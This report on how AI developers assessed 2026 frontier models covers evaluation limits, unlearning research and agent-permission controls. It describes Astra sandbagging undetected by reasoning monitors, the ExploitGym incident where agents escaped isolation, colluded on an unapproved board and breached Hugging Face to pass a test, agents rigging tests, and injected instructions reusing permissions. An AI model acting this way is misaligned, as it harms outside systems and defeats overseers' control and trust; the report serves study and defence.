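Outside tests by Irregular show that GPT-6 Astra is a large step up in capability, though many well-protected targets still withstood it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success on the CyScenarioBench benchmark rose from 27% to 59%. Irregular also tested Astra on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the easy, medium and hard challenges, and it found and exploited several zero-days. But it failed most of the medium and hard challenges, and neither model solved any in the top category.

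In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, and that it would halt development of such a model until it had specified Critical safeguards. It was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, when Astra may already have reached that level, so it had to work out what protection a Critical model needs while finding out whether it had one. It paused some of the work and concluded by 1 September that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release.

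The Critical designation describes what Astra is able to do, not whether it would attack anything without being told to. OpenAI tested this separately by giving models very hard hacking tasks and placing tempting security infrastructure nearby. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into that infrastructure in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. On 9 September, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence of failures in such tests does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere. Astra's result is still good news about unauthorized conduct, though not about misuse.

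### How Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1

The thresholds played a smaller part in Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from general release. The company says its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. This was one of the clearest cases of excess capability in 2026, and Anthropic relied on its judgement outside its threshold system.

For biological weapons, Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with experts of different calibre. Experts who tried the model found it very good at bringing together published research, sometimes across several fields. They found it much weaker at anything that needed a new approach, because it overcomplicated plans and struggled to tell feasible ideas from infeasible ones. Anthropic also asked people with biology PhDs to construct catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. Every plan they produced had critical shortcomings,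 whereas leading experts could consistently produce largely feasible plans. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the CB-2 threshold.

Some of the evidence pointed the other way. Mythos Preview was the first model to come close to leading experts on a test of designing and modelling biological sequences. For chemical weapons, Anthropic relied on two experts. It also admitted that, late in its evaluation process, it had found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities. It concluded that the model fell short of another threshold, for automated research, but it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

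Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed with Anthropic that this later model probably doesn't reach CB-2 either. But they thought the finding depended too heavily on a few people's opinions. Perhaps fewer than ten experts took part, and only three assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers also found no new automated test for CB-2 since late May.

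The reviewers also objected that the model had too little computation in a test where models and people design RNA sequences. The human participants could spend two to three hours on the task. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, which would cost about $50 at the price of the related Fable 5.1. The reviewers compared this with what Anthropic pays its researchers and estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. They asked Anthropic to raise the model's budget or publish how its score changes as the budget grows. The request is reasonable because AISI found that models can solve some cyber tasks only with much larger budgets, though the same may not be true in biology. A better score alone would probably not have reversed the finding, since Anthropic had already judged Mythos Preview to be below CB-2 despite its near-expert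 results on such a task.

The lack of outside assessment seems more serious. Anthropic gave third parties a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to study other risks, such as those from autonomous action, but it disclosed no outside assessment for chemical and biological weapons. The reviewers suggested that an independent assessor could at least see the unpublished data and ask questions, as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had done for an earlier Anthropic risk report. When a finding depends on expert judgement, readers can't repeat the test, so a second group of experts is the most useful check available.

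### When tests understate what a model can do

Testers can miss a capability by giving up too early. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of producing a working exploit on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, about 18% for 10 attempts and 98% for 200. A tester who tries 10 times will probably see nothing, but an attacker can try 200 times because a working exploit is easy to recognise. Weak prompts and poor tools also hide capabilities.

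OpenAI tries to avoid underestimating a model's capabilities by testing it at the most powerful settings, with the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses. If it planned to publish a model's weights, it would also train the model further, as an attacker could. Even so, it treats the results of any single round of tests as a lower bound on what people will eventually get the model to do.

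The model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to do badly on evaluations, it could do so without its monitors noticing. Those monitors read the model's written reasoning, and Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information there. OpenAI found this by instructing the model to evade detection, so the result does not show that Astra sandbags of its own accord, but it does make a low score from a model like Astra weaker evidence of limited ability than it used to be. OpenAI's framework calls for methods that overcome sandbagging or, failing that, a deliberately high estimate of the model's real ability.

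When tests understate a model's capability, continuing without restrictions can look safe when it isn't, and narrowing can look successful when it has failed. A developer who trains a model to lose a skill and then tests it with weak prompts may conclude that the skill is gone when it is only harder to bring out. If the weights have already been published, the developer can't correct the mistake. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on tests, is another reason to limit the model's authority, because withholding network access constrains the model even if the developer has misjudged its skills.

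### When tests overstate the danger

High scores can mislead too. If Astra had memorised the answers to ExploitBench, its 100% would have revealed little about how well it handles new flaws, which is why the second set of flaws mattered. A real attacker may also face defenders who notice the attack and respond. The gap between a test and an actual attack is probably greater for biological weapons, because a model could write an excellent protocol for someone who then fails to carry it out. Anthropic says its tests can't easily measure practical laboratory skill, the difficulty of obtaining materials or the constraints of running an operation.

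Whether a model passes a limit also depends on the baseline. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, and OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons uses those of 2021. A new model can add a lot to what attackers could do with those older tools even if it adds very little to what they can do with other current models. Anthropic made this kind of argument about the jailbreak in June, when it said other public models could find the same flaws.

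Overstating the danger makes freezing look necessary when monitoring, or routing a few kinds of request elsewhere, might be enough. Freezing also deprives defenders of a tool for finding flaws before attackers do. But moving the baseline with every release would let each developer justify its own release by pointing to the last one. OpenAI's framework allows a limited version of this argument. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, as long as it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remains more protective than the rival.

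## Can the excess capability be removed from the model?

A developer that finds its model exceeds a limit may want to narrow it at the level of the weights, removing the dangerous skill and releasing the rest. If this worked perfectly, the developer would not have to screen requests or vet users for that skill, because no prompt can bring out an ability the model doesn't have. The protection would also remain in an open-weight model, whose users can switch off any external filter.

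Researchers have tried three methods: keeping the relevant text out of the training data, suppressing the skill after training, and training the model so that the skill collects in parameters they can later delete. Most of the experiments use small models, which are too weak to show whether a dangerous skill has been removed, so researchers try to remove harmless knowledge, such as medicine or Korean, as a stand-in.

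### Keeping the knowledge out of the training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Data filtering removes text on a chosen topic before pretraining begins.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon from a model's training data. They used a language model to list key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data, and over 90% of documents met that condition. A small classifier could then check the rest and discard those it classified as hazardous. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

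The researchers compared a strong filter with a weak one. For most of the training data, both used only the word list, which removed 8.4% of the documents, many presumably harmless. In the final stage of training, the weak filter also used the classifier and removed 5% of the documents, against 9% for the strong filter. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. When they scored each answer to a weapons-related question separately, so that the models could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss in general knowledge or common-sense reasoning. However, the weapons questions tested factual knowledge, not whether a model could help someone carry out an attack.

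Filtering whole documents is crude, because a harmless document can contain a few lines on a dangerous subject. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned some French from phrases quoted in them. They therefore filtered individual tokens. They used a classifier to mark the medical tokens in each document, then either ignored those tokens when updating the model or replaced them with a blank.

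Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters this way, hoping to remove medicine while keeping biology. Replacing the tokens worked best. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were filtered, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The models with filtered tokens scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and slightly worse than normal on biology, with no visible loss in other subjects. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for using the method on much larger models.

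Rathi and Radford found that a model can learn to refuse medical questions even if it is ignorant of medicine. After the same refusal training, the model that had seen blanks in place of medical text refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. They suggest that it only had to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text.

### Unlearning after training

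Machine unlearning starts from a finished model and two sets of examples, one showing what the model should forget and the other what it should retain. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested three versions. The simplest, gradient difference, adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise

L(θ) = −L_forget(θ) + L_retain(θ)

where L_forget and L_retain measure how badly the model predicts the two sets. Because of the minus sign, training makes the model worse at the first set while keeping it good at the second. Another version, MaxEnt, pushes the model towards treating every possible next token as equally likely when it reads text from the forget set. The third, RMU, pushes the model's internal activity on that text in a random direction.

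These methods take little compute and need few labelled examples, but the model may keep the knowledge and merely stop showing it. Lee and colleagues demonstrated this with a 100-million-parameter model trained on English and Korean, and an "oracle" of the same size trained only on English. They trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs until the two behaved almost identically in both languages, which is the best result any method that works on outputs could achieve. But when they then trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual model learned the language much faster. A new model with random parameters, trained to copy the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did.

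So two models can behave alike while one of them still has most of what it needs to speak Korean. A possible remedy is to unlearn first and then train a new model on the unlearned model's outputs, which is called distillation. The new model learns only from those outputs, so it doesn't pick up abilities that no longer appear in them.

Distilling into an entirely new model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, sets

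θ_perturbed = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN

where θ_suppressed holds the parameters after unlearning, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to destroy. They then train the damaged model to imitate the unlearned one. A higher α makes the removal more durable but the repair more costly. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the durability of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computation.

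The results were more mixed on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about two billion parameters. UNDO slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity, but it lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by 4.88% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, since the repair used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

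### Confining the knowledge to parts that can be deleted

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the filter from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A looser filter would spare more harmless text but let more hazardous text through. Gradient routing is meant to avoid this tradeoff by training on everything and controlling where in the model the knowledge ends up. In an early demonstration, *Gradient Routing* (2024) directed what a 0.7-billion-parameter model learned from 20 virology-related tokens into a small group of neurons, which the researchers then deleted.

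Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version. They divide the model's parameters into θ_forget, a small part reserved for the unwanted topic, and θ_retain, which is everything else. In each training step, the computer calculates a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each parameter. What happens next depends on the label of the text:

- If the text belongs to the unwanted topic, the gradient becomes {∇θ_forget, 0}. Only the reserved parameters change.
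- If the text is known to be safe, θ_forget is zero while the model makes its prediction, so the model learns to manage without the reserved parameters.
- If the text has no label, training proceeds as normal.

After training, the developer sets θ_forget to zero for good.

This method handles unlabelled text better than filtering, which lets the model learn from any text the filter misses. Once the reserved parameters have started to specialise in a topic, further text on that topic mostly changes those parameters, even if it is unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a small model on English and Spanish stories, with 144 million Spanish tokens left unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish text.

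They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology, the subject of 3.7% of the text. The model was worse at biology than one trained without the biology articles. It was even worse at biology than a model trained without articles on biology or the neighbouring subjects of medicine, chemistry and the environment, but it knew more than that model about the neighbouring subjects. It also lost a little general knowledge, equivalent to training with about 5% less computation.

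Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add separate modules to the network instead of reserving part of it. Each layer of their system, GRAM, computes

h_out = Σ mᵢEᵢ(h_in)

where h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the core module, and each of the others belongs to one topic, such as virology. The switch mᵢ is 1 if a module is on and 0 if it is off, and the core is always on. Virology text always updates the virology module but updates the core only some of the time (half the time in their main experiment). Turning off the module removes what it learned, and a developer could leave it on for some users. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, GRAM removed topics about as well as filtering did.

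GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training data had no labels. In a test with 800-million-parameter models, it cut performance on the removed topics to the level that an ordinary model reaches after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering. The 60% result is better than it may sound, because much of the skill of predicting a virology paper is knowing how English and scientific writing work, which developers would want to keep.

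*Memorization Sinks* (2025) reported worse results with a similar method, which was used to confine passages that a model had memorised through repetition. The model was worse in general even before the researchers deleted anything, and deletion did further damage as training went on. This doesn't contradict the result from Shilov and colleagues, because they mask the gradients differently and memorised passages are not the same as a field of knowledge. But the two results suggest that the damage to general performance depends heavily on the details.

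### How easily does the ability come back?

Someone with a model's weights can try to restore a missing skill by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on relevant text. Researchers do the same to check whether the skill is gone, because they can't tell from ordinary questions whether the knowledge is missing or hidden.

| Experiment | Model size (parameters) | Topic removed | Result of further training |
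|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Weapons-related biology | Filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as models protected after training |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Recovery took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU |
| Roland and colleagues | 800 million | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, a rare programming language | About 0.5 million tokens mostly reversed MaxEnt; GRAM resisted about as well as filtering |
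| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Recovery took 92 million tokens after routing, 85–92 million after filtering and 13 million after RMU |
| Lee and colleagues | 100 million | Korean | Unlearned models recovered quickly; distilled ones recovered much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean |

In every experiment that compared them, knowledge that a model had unlearned was easier to restore than knowledge that it had never learned, or had learned only in parts of the model that were later deleted. The size of the difference varies a lot. Rathi and Radford found that recovery took only 1.5 times as much effort after filtering whole documents as after RMU, while *Deep Ignorance* found a tenfold gap. The two teams used different models, topics and unlearning methods, so it is hard to tell which figure a developer should expect.

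Unlearning can also fail by accident. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text and found that circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, quickly stopped working. Models whose training data had been filtered still lacked the harmful knowledge. A company that adapted an open-weight model to its own documents might therefore undo circuit breaking without meaning to.

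Even the best of these results falls well short of permanent removal. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a lot, because anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They think getting good training data would be harder, and note that a set of research materials on hazardous knowledge cost over $200,000 to make. I expect such data to be easier to get in cybersecurity, where defenders publish detailed accounts of flaws so that others can fix them.

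Unlearning's weakness matters less when the developer keeps the weights private, because outsiders can then fine-tune the model only if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. But Shilov and colleagues point out that jailbreaks, or just rephrasing a question, can also bring back suppressed knowledge. As of mid-2026, filtering remains the hardest safeguard to remove from a published model. The most tamper-resistant forms of unlearning have lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them.

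### What can a developer do about a finished model?

The most durable methods have to begin before training. By the time Anthropic learned how good Claude Mythos Preview was at writing exploits, it had already trained the model. Filtering the training data could have helped only if Anthropic had retrained the model and known which text to leave out.

Gradient routing lets a developer train and test the full model before deciding whether to delete the reserved parameters. But the developer must choose the topics and label at least some of the text before training. A developer that had set aside modules for virology and nuclear physics would have no module to delete if the model turned out to be unexpectedly capable in cybersecurity.

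Unlearning is the only one of the three methods that can respond directly to an unexpected skill, but it is also the most likely to hide the skill instead of erasing it. UNDO is more durable, but it costs 60–80% as much as retraining, which would be very expensive for a leading model. Lee and colleagues point out that developers often distil large models into smaller ones to save money, and could unlearn the skill before doing so. This would protect the small model at little extra cost, though the large one would still have the skill.

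A developer might therefore use unlearning to remove what it can from the current model, restrict that model in other ways, and filter the training data for the next one. By August 2025, several leading developers had said that they filtered pretraining data for harmful content, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell how well filtering works on the largest models, and the experiments described here used models with at most 6.9 billion parameters.

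### Can anyone remove the skill of finding software flaws?

Filtering training data works best on knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, such as the properties of a particular virus. The ability to find software flaws mostly isn't like this. To find a flaw, a model has to read code, work out what the code does with unexpected input, and notice where this differs from what the programmer intended. It does much the same when it fixes an ordinary bug. Mythos Preview's skill at exploits came with its general gains in coding, and no filter can remove those gains and leave a useful coding assistant.

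Roland and colleagues acknowledge that separating a dangerous ability cleanly from a useful one may be impossible with any method when the two overlap heavily. Their cybersecurity experiment is a weak test of this problem because the cybersecurity module learned from research papers, while the core learned from general code. Turning off the module made the model worse at predicting cybersecurity papers, but this is little evidence about whether it could still find a flaw in a program. The cybersecurity benchmark that Lee and colleagues used also tests knowledge, not the ability to break into a system.

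A developer could aim for something narrower, such as removing detailed accounts of known attack techniques. This might hold back a weak model, but a strong one could perhaps work out the techniques anyway, and defenders would lose an assistant that understood the attacks they face. The request behind the June suspension was to fix a codebase's flaws, and a model that couldn't do that would be a poor coding assistant.

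Removing knowledge also does little to prevent unauthorized conduct. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies, such as producing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests. In experiments by other researchers, filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. A coding agent can wipe a production database with ordinary commands, so removing its knowledge of exploits would prevent only some of the more sophisticated kinds of damage.

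### Knowledge that returns through documents

A model doesn't need to remember a fact if it can look it up. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models, which had done badly from memory, now did well. An agent could use web search in the same way to find the knowledge that filtering had removed.

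O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search engine can find the information, a person could find it too, so the model would add little. This argument is fair for isolated facts but less convincing for a model like Mythos Preview, which can combine sources that a novice would struggle to understand.

Circuit breaking partly fills this gap, because it disrupts the model's use of hazardous text even when the answer is in the prompt. Combined with filtering, it protected against several attacks better than either method alone. But none of the defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the documents.

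## Can the system keep its skills but lose some power to act?

A company that can't remove the exploit-writing skill from its coding assistant can still restrict what the assistant does. It leaves the model unchanged and reduces the assistant's authority. The company doesn't need to retrain anything or ask the developer for help, and it can restore the authority later if the limit proves too strict. It could take away:

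- tools, such as a command that deploys software;
- network reach, so that the assistant can't send the company's code elsewhere;
- credentials, such as the password for a production database;
- budget and running time, so that the assistant can't pursue a bad idea for days;
- the right to act unattended, so that the assistant works only while an engineer is watching.

A tight budget can also put some skills out of reach, as it did in AISI's cyber tests.

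Least privilege is the security principle that each part of a system should hold only the authority it needs for its current task. Companies often give an agent its permissions for a whole job, though it may need some of them for only a few minutes. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a monitor called PORTICO that grants such permissions when the agent needs them and then takes them back.

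### Taking a permission back in mid-task

Suppose the assistant has to add an optional time limit to a program's API file, which handles requests, and then to its serialization file, which converts data into a form that other programs can use. Before the work starts, someone writes a contract for the task. It lists the files the assistant can use from the beginning, the ones it may ask for later, the events that end a temporary permission, and whatever is always off limits. The task then goes like this:

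1. The assistant starts with the API file, the tests for that file, and a command to run them.
2. It tries to read some notes on packaging. The contract forbids this, so the monitor refuses.
3. It asks for the serialization file. The contract allows the request, so the monitor issues temporary handles, each valid for one file and one kind of action.
4. It uses the handles to read and edit the file.
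5. The tests pass, and the monitor cancels the handles.
6. The assistant tries an old handle again, and the monitor refuses.

The assistant may still remember the serialization file, but it can't open it without a new grant. It also can't extend a permission by claiming to need more time, because the monitor ignores such claims and relies on events it can observe, such as the results of tests it ran itself. An agent could rig the tests to pass, but that would only end its access sooner. A compromised agent would do better to keep the tests failing, which is a good reason for the contract to also end the permission when the phase of work ends.

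Agents often hand parts of a job to sub-agents, which should not end up with more authority than the agent that created them. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, represents this as a chain. If Kᵢ is the set of permissions at step i of the chain, each set must lie within the one before it:

Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ

The agent at the end of the chain can use only the permissions that appear in every set granted along it and have not expired. For example, an engineer who can read, edit, test, push and release code might give the assistant every permission except release, and the assistant might give a sub-agent only read and test. If a malicious web page takes over the sub-agent, the attacker can read and test the code but can't edit it. Expiry times follow the same rule, so an assistant with 20 minutes left can't give a sub-agent an hour.

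Now suppose the assistant opens a suspicious file halfway through the job. To stop it from pushing code, the monitor adds a step to the assistant's chain with the set {read, edit, test}. Before the next action, the monitor removes expired permissions, recomputes what the whole chain allows, and checks the action against the result. Any sub-agent the assistant creates from then on can have at most those three permissions.

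Sub-agents that are already running are harder to restrict. In Tallam's definition, the chain records the permissions the assistant held when it delegated the work, so these sub-agents would seem to keep their permission to push until the monitor narrows their chains too or the permission expires. Tallam requires every permission to expire, which limits the delay. Tallam's software for making these decisions applied the subset rule correctly in every trial and took only microseconds, but it has not yet been tested with a live agent in a full system.

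### Do temporary permissions work better than fixed ones?

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with three simpler setups, mostly using Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small coding model. Full access gave the agent every tool. A static allowlist gave it the same fixed set of tools for every task, with some basic limits on files. A coarse sandbox kept it inside the project folder and restricted its network access.

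The experiment had three suites of tasks, and the agent attempted each task five times. Suite A had 17 scenarios, or 85 runs, in which forbidden files and actions were within easy reach. Suite B had 37 coding tasks, many of which required extra access partway through. Suite C had 14 legitimate tasks surrounded by hostile or misleading material. A violation means the agent actually did something the contract forbade.

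| Result | Full access | Static allowlist | Coarse sandbox | PORTICO, no temporary grants | PORTICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suite A: violation rate | 100% | 82% | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Suite B: tasks completed | 97% | 97% | 97% | 21% | 87% |
| Suite C: tasks completed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Suite C: violation rate | 31% | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

PORTICO had no violations in Suite A even without temporary grants, so its success there came from a tight set of permissions written for each task. In Suite B, however, temporary grants raised completion from 21% to 87%. With a fixed list of permissions, the agent can either open the serialization file throughout the job, including at the wrong time, or not open it at all, in which case it can't finish. A permission tied to a phase of the task avoids both problems.

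To measure the effect of revoking permissions, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never revoked them. Both versions completed all ten runs of one test. When the agent later tried to reread the temporary file, PORTICO refused every time and the other version allowed it every time. In six further cases, the model received a malicious instruction to reuse an old permission to change a file, alter the project's version history or send data out. PORTICO blocked all six attempts, and the version without revocation blocked none.

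These results show that the mechanism can work, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would prevent harm in a real company. In the three main suites, the same contract defined what the monitor should block and what the scorer counted as a violation, so a correctly built monitor should score close to zero. Any mistakes in the contract would have carried over to the monitor. Santos-Grueiro also treats the five repeats as checks on reproducibility, not as independent evidence, which leaves 17 scenarios in Suite A. These aren't a random sample of real tasks, but even if they were, zero violations in 17 would be compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 16% (at 95% confidence).

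Santos-Grueiro then tried 14 tasks on real Python projects. Every arrangement, including full access, completed all 14 without a violation, so PORTICO had no advantage. In a further comparison of 42 task and model combinations, PORTICO completed 31, while the version that never cancelled permissions completed all 42. Some contracts had ended a permission too early and gave the agent no way to get it back. Writing contracts also takes time, which the study did not measure.

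### Hiding dangerous tools until someone authorizes them

Iyer and Babu (2026) tested a related method, risk-aware causal gating, in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*. Each tool is labeled with the facts it needs, the facts it produces and its risk level. The software works out a sequence of tools that leads from the current state to the goal, and shows the agent only the next one. A risky tool stays hidden until a trusted step has established that its use is authorized. For instance, an agent asked to reply to an email doesn't see the "send" tool until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient.

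Iyer and Babu wrote 80 tasks in which a dangerous tool looked useful too early, and attacked each task with three versions of a malicious instruction hidden in an email or file. Their agent was a simple program that followed the instruction whenever it could see the tool. The attacks worked every time when the agent could see all 100 tools, 75% of the time when it could see only tools that could run at that moment, and 25% of the time when it could see only the next useful one. With the authorization check added, none of the attacks worked, and the agent still completed all its ordinary tasks.

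The method needed tuning, though. It has a setting for how strongly to avoid risky tools. When this was too low, the software kept selecting a short route through a tool that it then withheld, so half of the tasks that required authorization failed.

For each of seven language models, exactly 25% of attacks succeeded without the check and none succeeded with it. This uniformity reflects the benchmark more than the models, because 20 of the 80 tasks contained a dangerous shortcut. When the attacker could forge the authorization, the success rate returned to 25%.

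Causal gating seems to reduce task completion less than PORTICO, which lowered it by ten percentage points in Suite B. But the tests of causal gating used simulated tools whose requirements and effects were specified in advance, so the agent was unlikely to discover halfway through a task that it needed something else, as often happens in real coding.

### Tracing a mistake back to a permission

Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026), in *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, suggest deciding which permissions to remove by starting from the mistakes an AI system makes on test questions about its intended job. For each mistake, the deployer asks which permissions the system would need for the mistake to cause real harm, and removes those that the right answer doesn't require.

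They illustrate this with a hypothetical assistant at a US intelligence agency. An analyst uploads 11 pages of handwritten notes from a top-secret briefing. Only some lines carry a classification. A second analyst, cleared only for secret material, asks for a summary. In one wrong answer, the assistant marks every unlabelled line "unclassified" and includes those lines in the summary. If one of them is really top secret, the second analyst sees it without the required clearance.

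The assistant can cause this leak in full only if it has permission both to add markings to the notes and to summarize lines that had none. Pistillo and colleagues would remove both permissions. If the assistant could still add markings, it might label a line "unclassified" and then summarize it as a properly marked line. Removing only its permission to add markings would let it put unmarked lines straight into the summary, which is another of the wrong answers.

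The assistant can still read all the notes, suggest a marking for each unlabelled line with a level of confidence, and summarize the lines that were already marked secret or below. That is enough for it to respond correctly, by telling the analyst what it left out and sending its suggestions to a human for review. This slows the agency somewhat. The analyst gets an incomplete summary, even if every missing line turns out to be harmless, and a trained person has to check the markings. The delay is small for 11 pages, but it could become a large backlog if the agency processes thousands of documents a day.

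Pistillo and colleagues did not apply their question to a real system, and they assume the agency can enforce the limits. Their method also finds only the mistakes that a test provokes. It is probably most useful for deployers who already have good tests but don't know where to start cutting permissions.

### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

An agent allowed to read confidential files and message outsiders can leak the files without exceeding its permissions. Iyer and Babu assign risk levels to one tool at a time, and they acknowledge that these levels miss such dangers.

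Tallam's remedy is to have the monitor track what has happened in the session. Once an agent has read confidential material, for example, the monitor could block all outside messages until the session ends. The monitor would also check the agent's whole plan before the agent starts. Such rules catch only the combinations of steps that someone has thought of, and they block some legitimate work, such as sending a client a report based on the client's own confidential file. They can also fail when the steps happen in different sessions. One agent might copy confidential material to a shared folder, and another agent, with no record of reading confidential files, might send it out.

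### When the agents get past the limit

A permission limit also depends on the software that enforces it. Santos-Grueiro assumes that agents can't escape the sandbox or bypass the monitor, and Iyer and Babu assume that an agent can't call a hidden tool. This kind of assumption failed badly with OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well several models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off to measure their full skill. In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described a highly isolated environment in which the models could use the network only to install software packages through an internal service. The models escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for a way to pass the test.

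Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were all supposed to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board nobody had approved. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

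According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. Most of the agents already had the answers but kept going because they wrongly believed the test also checked how they had found the answers.

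The limit had failed before. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how serious this was. They rebuilt the affected service, and by 8 July the agents were online again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

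The setting was unusual because OpenAI had told the models to hack, removed some safeguards, and given them tasks that might have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. An ordinary coding assistant has much less reason to attack its surroundings. Still, relying on a network barrier alone would be unwise for a model whose excess skill is breaking through barriers. The same barrier is better suited to a model that is dangerously skilled in, say, biology but not good at hacking.

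A cap on budget or running time might also have helped. OpenAI says agents using an enormous amount of reasoning drove most of the incident, and a cap could have stopped many of them early. But a low cap may keep testers from seeing what a model can do, which was the purpose of the test. OpenAI instead tightened isolation and internet access, and spent more on monitoring the models' reasoning. It said in July that its stricter controls came "at the cost of research velocity", and it later paused some training as well.

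### Advice needs very little permission

None of these limits stops a user from copying a dangerous answer off the screen, and Tallam's architecture leaves aside what the model says.

Permissions do control information the system has to fetch. The intelligence assistant can't reveal the contents of a document it has no permission to open. Restricting permissions can also make some advice worse. Writing an exploit usually takes many rounds of testing, which a model can't do if it can't run code. But a user can run each attempt and paste the result into the conversation.

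## Can one model be split between different groups of users?

A working exploit for a Firefox flaw is useful both to the engineer repairing the flaw and to a criminal who wants to use it. Both may type the same request, so a filter that checks only the request can't reliably tell them apart. Partitioning adds information about who is asking, so the developer can offer exploit-writing only to users it has checked.

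### From Project Glasswing to Fable and Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld the whole Claude Mythos Preview model from users outside its Project Glasswing partnership. This gave the partners time to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic as predicting that such capabilities would soon spread, potentially to people with no commitment to using them safely. The company later added about 150 organizations in more than fifteen countries to the project. By June, according to TechSpot, Glasswing users had reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems, though that count doesn't show how many they fixed.

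Withholding the whole model also kept its harmless skills from the public. A bank that wanted help moving old code to a new language, for example, had to use a weaker model. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing, it said a general release would need safeguards that were both strong and precise, which no developer had yet built, to its knowledge.

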